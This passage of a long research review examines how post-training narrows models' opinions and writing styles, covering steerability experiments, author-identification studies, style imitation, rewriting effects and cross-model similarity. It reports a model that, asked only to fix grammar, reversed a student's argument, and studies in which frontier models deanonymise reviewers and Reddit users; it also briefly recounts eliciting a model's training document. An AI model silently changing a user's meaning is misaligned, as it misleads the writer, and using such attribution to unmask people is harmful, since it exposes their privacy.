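The SFT data contained no disagreement, yet the models almost stopped following the opposite view. Steerability had already fallen to 27 percent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The models had also picked up a general leaning rather than a list of answers. On work and family, which the training questions never touched, they chose the trained pole 99 percent of the time and could follow both poles on only 1 percent of questions.

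With RLHF, the trained pole's share rose from 52 percent at a β of 0.2 to 90 percent at 0.02, in line with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. (Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse, so their β of 50 is 0.02 in the notation used so far.) At 0.2, the training pressure was weak and most models stayed on whichever side they had favoured before training, so the 52 percent is an average in which opposite leanings cancelled out.

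In the DPO runs, the models almost always expressed the trained pole by default, whatever the value of β. But steerability stayed above 80 percent at the largest β (2) and fell below 25 percent at the smallest (0.05). A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and training this way can apparently give it a firm default view while leaving it able to express the opposite one.

The RLHF percentages need some caution. The tests compare the probabilities of the labels A and B, but after RLHF most models gave the two labels a combined probability below 40 percent, so the tests often compare two unlikely replies. The SFT result is more reliable, because steerability was still no higher than 0.9 percent in the six Llama runs that kept at least 80 percent of the probability on the two labels.

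### Failing to recognise the other view

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to tell which answer fits the requested view, or it may be able to tell and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition failed as well. To probe the connection, they took the one-sided Llama models and trained them further on recognition questions only, covering both poles. Steerability rose to 95 percent, higher than before any of the training, while the default stayed on the trained pole for 90 percent of questions. (It held less well in some runs than in others, and in one it slipped to 35 percent.)

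The recovery is striking because the extra training did not require the models to adopt a view. But the recognition and steering prompts have almost the same wording, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from transfer between two similar tasks.

The results in free prose suggest that training weakened the models' ability to argue the other side but did not remove it. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options, asked the models to reply in their own words, and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested view. When told to argue against their training, the Llama models scored 6.28 at the start of SFT and 5.12 at the end. Yet in the multiple-choice test, the same models picked the trained option on almost every question, whatever the instruction.

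Part of the "failure to recognise" may therefore be a habit of picking one kind of option, learned from hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Someone who asked one of these models for an essay would notice a much smaller loss than the fall from 88 percent to 0.9 percent implies. The change in the default carried over to prose more than the loss did. Without instructions, the average written reply moved from 4.00 to 6.09, about 70 percent of the way from neutral to the trained end of the scale, although the models had never trained on written answers.

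Two other results complicate the explanation. In free prose, the RLHF models became less steerable as training went on, but a smaller β did not make this worse, and the runs with the smallest β ended up among the most steerable. The researchers also repeated the SFT experiment with US survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, while recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. This drop in steerability was smaller than in the first SFT experiment, and lost recognition can't explain it.

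### Putting disagreement back

Dierking and colleagues also varied disagreement directly. Before fitting the reward models for RLHF, they flipped the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions, to imitate raters who split 75 to 25 or 55 to 45. This is how often the trained models chose the majority's pole by default:

| Labels that favour the trained pole | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
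|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels to represent dissent made almost no difference. The reward models fitted to those labels still scored the majority's answer higher on most questions, including new ones, so the language model received nearly the same signal as if everyone had agreed. With 45 percent flipped, the reward models were close to chance accuracy and the gaps between their scores were tiny, but strong optimization pressure still shifted the language model's default noticeably.

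The mixed labels did not narrow the models clearly more than the unanimous ones did, which suggests that averaging over people was not the main cause of the narrowing. The difference between 52 and 58 percent means little, since the researchers ran each setting only once. The result fits the theory, in which disagreement slows the collapse and a small β exaggerates whatever majority remains.

Flipped labels imitate real disagreement poorly, however, because every question had a single label and the dissent fell on questions at random, whereas real raters' tastes are more consistent. Each question also had only two options, which left no room for an inoffensive compromise like the calm grey sea in the earlier example, which won because nobody ranked it last. The experiment therefore tests how training amplifies a majority, but it can't test whether pooled votes favour answers that nobody loves.

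### Thirty models, one author each

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised what happened in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to write each passage from its summary.

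For comparison, 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitated the same authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers saw one human excerpt and one model excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style or the better written one. The judges were the 28 writers themselves, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They also judged imitations by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that relied on prompting alone. In this table of odds ratios, a figure above 1 means that readers favoured the models, and a figure below 1 means that they favoured the human writers:

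| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios make the experts' choices look more lopsided than they were. After fine-tuning, the estimated chance that an expert would pick the model's excerpt was 74 percent for style and 58 percent for quality. The reversal is still large, and it held for most authors. For style, 29 of the 30 models won more than half of their comparisons.

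Fine-tuning also removed the usual chatbot style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts had tended to dislike the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written, partly because those contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained any measurable part of experts' preferences.

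This result counts against the idea that next-token training makes prose more average, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. It also suggests that the default style left by post-training is fairly easy to change. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81. Imitations were no better for authors with longer collected works.

The models beat human writers who were also imitating someone else's voice, not the authors themselves. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the results rest on 30 short pieces of prose. Every excerpt also followed a detailed description of a passage by the real author, who had therefore already made many of the choices that Chiang considers essential to art, such as what happens and in what order. The experiment showed that the models could write in an author's manner, but it didn't test whether they could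 decide what that author would write about.

The same theory covers these models and the one-sided models of Dierking and colleagues, even though the two results seem to point in opposite directions. SFT pulls a model towards the distribution of its training examples. An author's collected works vary in mood, subject and sentence structure, so the target is a wide distribution that reflects one person's habits throughout. When training always labels the individualist answer as correct, the target has no spread. The range a model keeps depends on the variety in the source as well as on the number of people behind it. But Chakrabarty and colleagues tested each model only on its own author, so their study does not show whether a model trained on one novelist can still write like another.

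The general readers' choices are also relevant to what happens when developers pool ratings. Before any fine-tuning, these readers picked the prompted models' writing over the human writers' in 50 to 62 percent of quality comparisons, depending on the model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the explanations that judges wrote for their choices. It apparently uses the same experts and excerpts, so it is not an independent replication. Its 131 lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

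Raters who resemble the lay judges would reward smooth prose even if nobody averaged their votes. The lay judges in the 2025 study also agreed very little about the quality of the prompted excerpts, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small β turns slight majorities like these into a uniform style.

### A written character in place of raters

Developers can also replace the raters' votes used in ordinary RLHF with a model's rankings based on a written document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model to have. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers, and the company can train later versions on both.

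A model trained on a description of its values can retain a recognisable copy of the text. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

Claude's training involves more than a crowd of raters voting on answers. Raters may still play a part, but Anthropic's announcement does not explain how much human rating remains. The constitution does not represent one person's outlook either, since it has two lead authors and many contributors, including several Claude models, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts. Other developers' practice is harder to establish. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trains its models to follow its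 Model Spec, a published list of desired behaviours, but adds that the companies keep the full details private. Current post-training therefore combines pooled human preferences with other methods, in a proportion that outsiders can't determine.

Maiya and colleagues built an open version of the method so that others could study it. (One of them is Nathan Lambert, who blames bland prose partly on optimising for the average user.) They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. The training then had these steps:

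1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, played the character and answered a set of prompts.
2. DPO trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to the ones it would normally give.
3. The smaller model wrote 12,000 texts in its new character, some of them reflections on itself and others conversations with a copy of itself.
4. SFT trained the model on those texts.

No human rater compared any answers. The researchers repeated the process for small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3.

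The resulting models often differed more in style than in substance. When a user asked where to buy steroids, several versions of Llama declined to help, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

To measure the change in character, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. GLM 4.5 Air then guessed the trait from the reply. The researchers used thousands of these choices to score about 150 traits, with the method used to rate chess players. After training on the loving character, the scores spread out, so each model had stronger preferences about how to behave. The three models also became much more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings of the traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

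Training on a single written source made the models less like the standard assistant and more like one another. Different documents would presumably have kept them distinct, since the same Llama model could become a recognisable cynic or poet. Similarity between companies' models is therefore weak evidence that pooling raters' preferences caused it, because developers with similar ideas of a good assistant could produce similar characters without asking any raters.

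The evidence is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the example answers in the first step and later judged which traits the trained models showed. Human judges would make the finding more convincing. The trait scores also measure what a model prefers, not what it can still do. A loving model that avoids arrogance may still be able to play an arrogant character, or it may have lost some of that ability. Trained characters held up better than prompted ones when the models were told to drop them, which could be seen as firmness or as a loss of steerability.

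### Personal preferences instead of pooled ones

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should fit models to individual users. She says pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist and treats real differences of taste as noise. If 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct. Someone in that 40 percent who is also in the minority on formality and detail gets a model that doesn't match their preferences on any of the three.

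Gârbacea also describes the pooled result as a middle position that may satisfy neither side. This failure differs from the 60-to-40 case, where the majority gets exactly what it wants. Both are possible under the theory of pooled votes, depending on whether the answers raters compare include a compromise.

Gârbacea surveys several ways to personalise a model. Developers can train a small set of extra parameters for each user, split the reward model into a shared part and a personal part, or put a description of the user's preferences into the prompt. She cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark that tests how well models use information about a particular user. This is good evidence that knowing the user helps, but poor evidence about pooling, because the personalised models have information that the others lack. She accepts that personalisation could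 trap people in filter bubbles or make manipulation easier, and she proposes safety rules that would apply to everyone.

Personalisation would remove the disagreement between raters, but each model would still be optimised to satisfy its user. A user with consistent tastes supplies much the same signal as the unanimous labels in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, where models became worse at expressing the opposite view. Personal models could therefore differ widely from one another while each became worse at representing anything its user disliked. Adapting one shared model through its prompt avoids this, but works only if the model is still steerable.

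None of these studies compares personal with pooled preference training at equal pressure. Using the same β for both would not make the pressure equal. Suppose one rater would choose the first of two answers 95 percent of the time, and a pool of raters splits 70 to 30 in its favour. The Bradley-Terry gaps are then 2.94 and 0.85, so the personal model would need a β about three and a half times as large to end up with the same odds between the two answers. A fair test could instead train both kinds of model until they had moved equally far from the reference model, and then compare their range.

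Developers could also keep one shared model and decide how often it should express each view. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the RLHF objective that grows as the model's mix of views departs from a chosen target. If κ is the strength of that penalty, the best solution gives each view a share proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, with α = κ/(κ + β)

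In the earlier example, ordinary training at a β of 0.05 turns a vote of 55 to 45 into 98 to 2. If the target is set at 55 to 45, the majority's share falls to 89 percent with κ also at 0.05, and to 64 percent with κ at 0.45. The extra penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, training still favours the highest-scoring ones, so a model could keep both opinions about the sea but express each one in the same stock phrase every time.

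In a preliminary test with two pairs of cultural dimensions, the method moved a model's default towards the rewarded pole on one dimension and brought its mix of views on the other closer to the target. To save computing, the researchers matched the target across all the relevant prompts rather than for each prompt. A model can therefore meet the target by always giving the individualist answer to some questions and always the collectivist answer to others.

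## Tests with individual writers' texts: recognising, imitating and rewriting them

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on a novelist's books, and it could then write in that novelist's manner. Most people use a general model that hasn't been fine-tuned on their writing. Such a model might recognise a person's writing, imitate it from a few samples, or edit a draft without changing the voice. A model that does well at one of these tasks can do badly at another.

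### Using the loss to identify an author

Cross-entropy loss can measure how well a text fits an author's habits. Suppose one model is trained only on Ruth's letters and another only on Charlie's. Ruth closes nine letters in ten with "regards", so for the closing word of a new letter by her, the expected loss is 0.33 under her model and 2.08 under Charlie's. A reader with an unsigned letter can calculate its loss under both models and attribute it to the author whose model gives the lower loss.

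In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They used about 643,000 tokens of each author's prose for training and held back one book. They stopped training every model at the same loss so that none had an advantage, and repeated the process ten times with fresh samples. The model trained on the held-back book's author always had the lowest loss on that book, so the lowest loss identified the author correctly every time.

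The size of the gap also shows how different two authors are. If L_j(i) is the loss of author j's model on a book by author i, Stropkay and colleagues define the distance between the two as

d(i, j) = ½ [L_j(i) − L_j(j)] + ½ [L_i(j) − L_i(i)]

The distance between two authors is the average extra loss that each author's model has on the other author's book. L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote books about the land of Oz, were close together, while Austen and Thompson were far apart. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, as most scholars now do, although it was first published under Baum's name.

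To find out what the models had learned, the researchers trained new models on altered texts. The models reliably picked up the habits of six of the eight authors when function words such as "the" and "of" were blanked out, and of five when everything except function words was blanked out. They did so for only three when each word was replaced by its part of speech. Subject matter therefore helps to identify an author, as do function words, which have little to do with the subject.

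The experiment shows that next-token training alone can capture an individual's style, but not that a general model keeps that style. Each small model learned from only one author, so that author's style wasn't averaged with anyone else's. A general model uses one set of parameters for millions of writers and has to infer from the context which of them wrote the text. Each of the eight authors had also published more than 600,000 tokens, which few people do.

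### Naming the author of an unseen text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave each general model one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. A model could have memorised a published text along with its byline, so the researchers used only texts whose authors had never been made public or texts published very recently.

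The largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the paper's authors, Hal Daumé III, had been a programme co-chair of the conference, and he ran this part alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. Picking at random from the 3,342 names would succeed about 0.03 percent of the time, and the models did not even have the names. These were its results on some of the sets:

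| Texts | Correctly attributed by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 56% |
| Reviews for the Nature family of journals | 78% |
| New papers on language processing (any one co-author) | 46% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 31% |
| Stories by authors with over a million Goodreads ratings | 100% (15 of 15) |

Other models did worse. On the ICML reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 49 percent of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 38 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 22 percent and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 percent. Fable 5.2 came out shortly after the researchers finished collecting the recent texts, so it could in theory have been trained on a few of them. Opus 5.5 came out before any of those texts existed, and it still identified the users who wrote 17 percent of the Reddit comments.

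Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a writer's work a model had probably read. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 how well it knew each writer, giving only the name. It identified 92 percent of stories by authors it said it knew well, 20 percent of those by moderately familiar authors and, as the theory predicts for rare authors, none of the 91 by authors it didn't know. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 attributed 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the past year.

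More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 with Reddit users it rated a little familiar, raising its accuracy from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 38 percent at the highest. For users it rated very familiar, accuracy barely changed, from 88 to 89 percent. So a model can hold information about an individual that does not show in answers it gives with little reasoning.

Some of this success comes from what the texts are about rather than from the writer's voice. A review of a paper on a narrow topic must come from one of the few people who work on that topic, and a Reddit comment about a programming language has a limited number of plausible authors. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79 percent of comments in a forum about C++ but only 13 percent in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase human texts, which only partly hid the writers' identities because clues in the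 content remained.

But content clues can also be part of someone's perspective. A reviewer who always asks for the same missing experiment is recognisable by a view about what good research needs, even after the review is reworded. These results don't separate such habits from facts about a person's speciality. Separating them would require texts by several people on the same subject, ideally people who disagree about it.

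Even with that uncertainty, the results are hard to reconcile with a strong averaging claim. These models had been through both pretraining and post-training. If either had merged all writers into one, no prompt could have recovered the name of one reviewer among thousands. The claim remains plausible for writers whose work barely appears in a model's training data. But a model's failure to name an unfamiliar writer doesn't prove that it can't pick up their style, because it can't name someone absent from its training data, however well it follows the style of a text in its prompt.

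### Imitating a writer from a few samples

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, can imitate a person's writing style from samples. The texts were by 400 people and came from four collections: news articles, emails from the company Enron, Reddit posts and personal blogs. A model received five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. For comparison, some models received only the summary.

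They judged the results in four ways:

- An attribution program chose the likeliest authors from everyone in the same collection.
- A verification program judged whether the imitation and the original text had the same author.
- A style profile compared countable features, such as word categories and punctuation, with those of the author's other texts.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, judged whether a human or a model had written the text.

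The next table shows how often the right author was among the attribution program's top five guesses. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time for the 50 journalists, 5 percent for the 100 Reddit users or bloggers, and about 3 percent for the 150 email writers.

| Kind of text | Author's real texts | Gemini 2.0 Flash, summary only | Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 88% | 92% |
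| Emails | 80% | 29% | 60% |
| Reddit posts | 90% | 19% | 36% |
| Blog posts | 96% | 20% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a personal style in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The news result is weak evidence of imitation, because the model scored 88 percent before it saw any of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover distinct subjects, so the summary alone was enough to identify most of them. The samples added only 4 points for news, compared with 31 for emails, 16 for Reddit and 25 for blogs (calculated before rounding), so by this measure the model learned more from the bloggers' samples than from the journalists'.

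Which genre is hardest to imitate also depends on the measure. The verification program accepted 66 percent of Gemini's Reddit imitations but only 21 percent of its imitated blog posts, although blogs did better in the attribution test. The style profiles give the opposite ranking. In a smaller follow-up that averaged three models, 83 percent of the imitated blog posts were closer to the right author's profile than to anyone else's, compared with 82 percent of real blog posts in the main test. So models seem to reproduce a blogger's countable habits fairly well but miss something that the trained programs detect.

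The imitations did less well against GPTZero, which detects AI-written text. It classified 54 percent of Gemini's imitated emails as human writing, the highest share for any model or genre, but less than 1 percent of GPT-4o's news articles, Reddit posts and blog posts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is especially good at identifying text from OpenAI's models. Most of the imitations still combined some of the person's traits with a recognisable chatbot style.

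Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the results. Attribution was worse when the samples were on the same topic as the new text, and for emails the score fell from 69 to 36 percent. The researchers suggest that samples from one topic show too little of how the author's writing varies. Giving the model the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, increased the share of outputs that GPTZero classified as human in every genre. The opening may steer the model away from the assistant's voice, much as base models produced more varied metaphors when prompted with an unfinished sentence than with a chatbot's greeting.

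The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes an imitation more rigid than the writer's own prose, as with Ruth's letters. This would weaken imitations of a blogger who mixes moods and registers more than imitations of a news agency's house style, so the setting may exaggerate the difference in results between formal and informal writing.

We therefore don't know how large the gap between published and everyday writers is. Models are trained on more text by published writers, and Desai and colleagues' results show how much that matters for recognition. But fame did not guarantee a good imitation. When Chakrabarty and colleagues prompted models to imitate well-known authors without fine-tuning, expert readers clearly preferred imitations by human writers. Neither study compared famous and unknown authors directly by giving the same models the same number of samples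 from each.

The age of the models is another reason for caution. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a human or an AI had supplied a text's wording, and which had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right 27 percent of the time, and Fable 5.2 did so 91 percent of the time. Models have evidently become much more sensitive to style since GPT-4o, though that doesn't necessarily make them better at imitating it.

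### Rewriting: smaller differences between writers

Most people who use a model for writing ask it to improve a draft rather than to imitate someone. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a study of this use in Nature Human Behaviour, led by Zhivar Sourati, who also led the opinion paper on homogenisation. His team analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. The study has two parts, and one supports stronger conclusions than the other.

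In the controlled part of the study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of human-written texts. The variation in writing complexity between texts fell by 21 to 50 percent. The content mostly stayed the same, with 87 percent of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Because each rewritten text can be compared with its original, the rewriting must have caused the fall in variation.

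The other part followed published writing over time. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and the complexity of language kept falling as language model use grew. These trends can't isolate the cause, because topics, websites' rules and the mix of people who post also change over time, and some writers may have picked up a chatbot's phrasing without using one. The trends are consistent with the controlled result but add little proof.

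Sourati's team also tested how much the texts still revealed about their authors. Some writers had completed questionnaires about their personal traits, and the team used computer models to infer those traits from the texts. Accuracy was six percentage points lower on average after rewriting. How much this matters depends on the starting accuracy. If guessing would be right half the time, a fall from 60 to 54 percent would remove more than half of the advantage over guessing, while a fall from 90 to 84 percent would remove about a seventh.

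Rewriting weakened some clues about the writer and left others intact. Pronouns became a weaker sign of extraversion, and words about the future became a weaker sign of age. Religious words still indicated a concern with moral purity, and words for negative emotions still indicated neuroticism. This partly resembles the result with paraphrased texts, where clues in the content survived better than clues in the wording. However, words about friends, which are surely content, lost their link with loyalty.

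All three rewriting models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with current models.

### Rewriting: changed conclusions

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used somewhat newer models in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* and reached a more worrying conclusion about meaning. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. Jared Perlo covered the study for NBC News in *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*.

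In one experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it only lightly or not at all, for instance to look something up, and 27 had it generate much of their text. Compared with the 45 people without access, these heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with what they had written.

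Heavy users' essays were also more often neutral. The share that took no side was 69 percent higher than in the group without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the control group's essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 51 percent. (The paper's introduction describes it as a 70 percent change in stance, which sounds like a far larger effect.)

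The researchers randomised access to the model but not heavy use, so the experiment supports a causal claim less than its design suggests. People without strong views on money may have been happier to let the model write. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the paper's main comparison uses only the heavy users. The light users' essays resembled those of the control group, which could mean that light use is harmless or that people with more to say chose to use the model less.

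The paper's other main experiment avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received an expert's comments and revised their essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

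The students made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. In general revisions, the models reduced pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent, whereas the students changed neither by much more than 5 percent. When instructed to make minimal edits, the models still reduced pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. They also tended to remove personal anecdotes.

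Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which now contradicted the rest of the argument, and dropped the "perhaps".

Students revising their own essays are a demanding standard for comparison, because they still sound like themselves. A copy editor who had never met the student would also change the voice somewhat, though no competent editor would reverse a claim while correcting grammar. The experiment included no such editors, so it can't show how much of the change in voice is specific to models.

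Sourati's team found that rewriting largely preserved meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that it changed meaning. The measures may explain some of the conflict, because both results rely partly on programs that score how similar two texts are overall. If "benefits" and "drawbacks" swapped places in a text, the topic and nearly all the words would stay the same, so the two versions could score as very similar while arguing opposite positions. Such programs can also respond to style, so some of the shift that Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to meaning may come from a more formal tone. The reversed argument about self-driving cars is more convincing than either score, but Abdulhai and colleagues do not count how often edits reversed an argument.

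Abdulhai and colleagues also compared 18,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, using 9,000 papers that each had one review written by a person and one that a detector classified as written entirely by a model. The generated reviews were less likely to discuss clarity and more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility. If reviewers are recognisable partly by what they care about, having a model write the review removes that evidence as well as their style. The generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, although the abstract describes the difference as a full point.

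### Towards the average, or somewhere else

When an editor reduces the variation between writers, it may be moving their texts towards the group's average or towards a style of its own. Suppose three people use 2, 6 and 10 pronouns per hundred words. An editor that averaged them would bring all three to 6, leaving the group's average unchanged. An editor with a strong style of its own might bring all three to 3. The variation disappears in both cases, so its loss alone does not show that the editor averaged the writers.

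The essays on self-driving cars look more like the second case, because pronoun use fell sharply across the whole group. Abdulhai and colleagues also plotted the essays by meaning and found that the models' versions moved into a region that contained none of the students' original essays. So the models did not pull the essays towards the students' own average, but they might have pulled them towards the average of another group, such as people who write formal reports. That would fit Sourati and colleagues' earlier point about whose writing dominates the training text.

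The models' conclusions did not always move to the middle either. Hedging by the assistant would explain why the essays about money became more neutral, but not why the edited essays about cars moved towards support for the technology.

### Recognising a voice and flattening it

Together, these studies suggest that a model can recognise a writer's voice and still fail to preserve it. Information about many individual writers has survived training, so the flattening must happen at least partly when the model generates text, and a different prompt or further training could reduce it. The evidence of success is weakest for writers with little text in the training data, whose voice the model has to infer from the draft or samples.

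Recognition is also easier than imitation, so it proves less about how much of a voice has survived. Imagine a general model that has only half learned the difference between Ruth and Charlie. It expects "regards" in 55 percent of her letters and 45 percent of his, when the true figures are 90 and 10. It then reads a hundred letters by one of them, of which 90 close with "regards" and 10 with "cheers". Starting from even odds, it would favour Ruth by

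(0.55/0.45)^80

or more than nine million to one. Yet if a user asked it for a hundred letters in Ruth's style, only about 55 would close with "regards". Many weak clues add up to a confident identification, but each word of an imitation has to come from those same weak clues. A model can therefore name an author almost perfectly and write an imitation that is close to the average of everybody.

For well-known novelists, fine-tuning on their books closed much of this gap. An ordinary request to edit a draft gives the model much less evidence of the writer's style. Preference training probably does little to reward preserving that style, because a rater comparing two edits of a stranger's essay can judge which reads more smoothly but doesn't know how the stranger usually writes. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that training on ratings favours text that most people find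 convincing, though they did not test it.

No study here had one model recognise, imitate and rewrite the same people's writing. The best recognition results come from models released in 2026, while the imitation and rewriting results come from older or smaller models. A current model might preserve more of a writer's individuality when rewriting a draft than those models did.

Author recognition could also help language models edit a text without erasing the writer's style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that attributes news articles to their authors by combining measurements of style with a language model's reasoning. The system then uses that reasoning to guide a rewrite that makes the author harder to identify while keeping the meaning. In principle, the same procedure could instead reject any edit that made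 the writer less recognisable. The system would need to judge style separately from subject, because it could still recognise a writer by their subject after an edit had removed all of their style.

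## Comparisons of released models with one another

A writer who dislikes how one assistant changes a draft can switch to another company's, but this helps only if the assistants differ. The evidence on whether they do looks contradictory. Models from different developers often answer an open question with the same idea, sometimes in the same words, yet a trained classifier can identify which of five models wrote a single answer with 97 percent accuracy.

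### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models sound alike. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as one for a joke about electric vehicles. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

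They compared pairs of answers using embeddings, the same kind of numerical summary of meaning used to measure variety in the Verbalized Sampling study. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

A model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose developers are in China and the United States, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". (Another of the paper's examples is less impressive. Two models produced the same motto word for word, but both were Alibaba's.)

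In the most famous example, Jiang and colleagues report that 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. They also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61 percent of response pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training.

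### The similarity to expect without convergence

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a null baseline, the similarity one would measure if there were no convergence. Suppose two metaphors that call time a river score 0.9, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor score 0.7, and a river metaphor and a paragraph about oxygen score 0.1. A model that always called time a river would average 0.9, but a model that never repeated an idea would still average 0.7, because all its answers would be short English metaphors about time.

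Now take a model that writes about rivers half the time and thieves the other half. Half of its pairs share an idea, so its average is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8

This model seems to have gone seven-eighths of the way to complete repetition if the baseline is 0.1, but halfway if it is 0.7.

Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests as their baseline, the equivalent of the oxygen paragraph. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original data, which covered 43 of the models, to build a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. To find these pairs, a program grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each answer to 15 requests.

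| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
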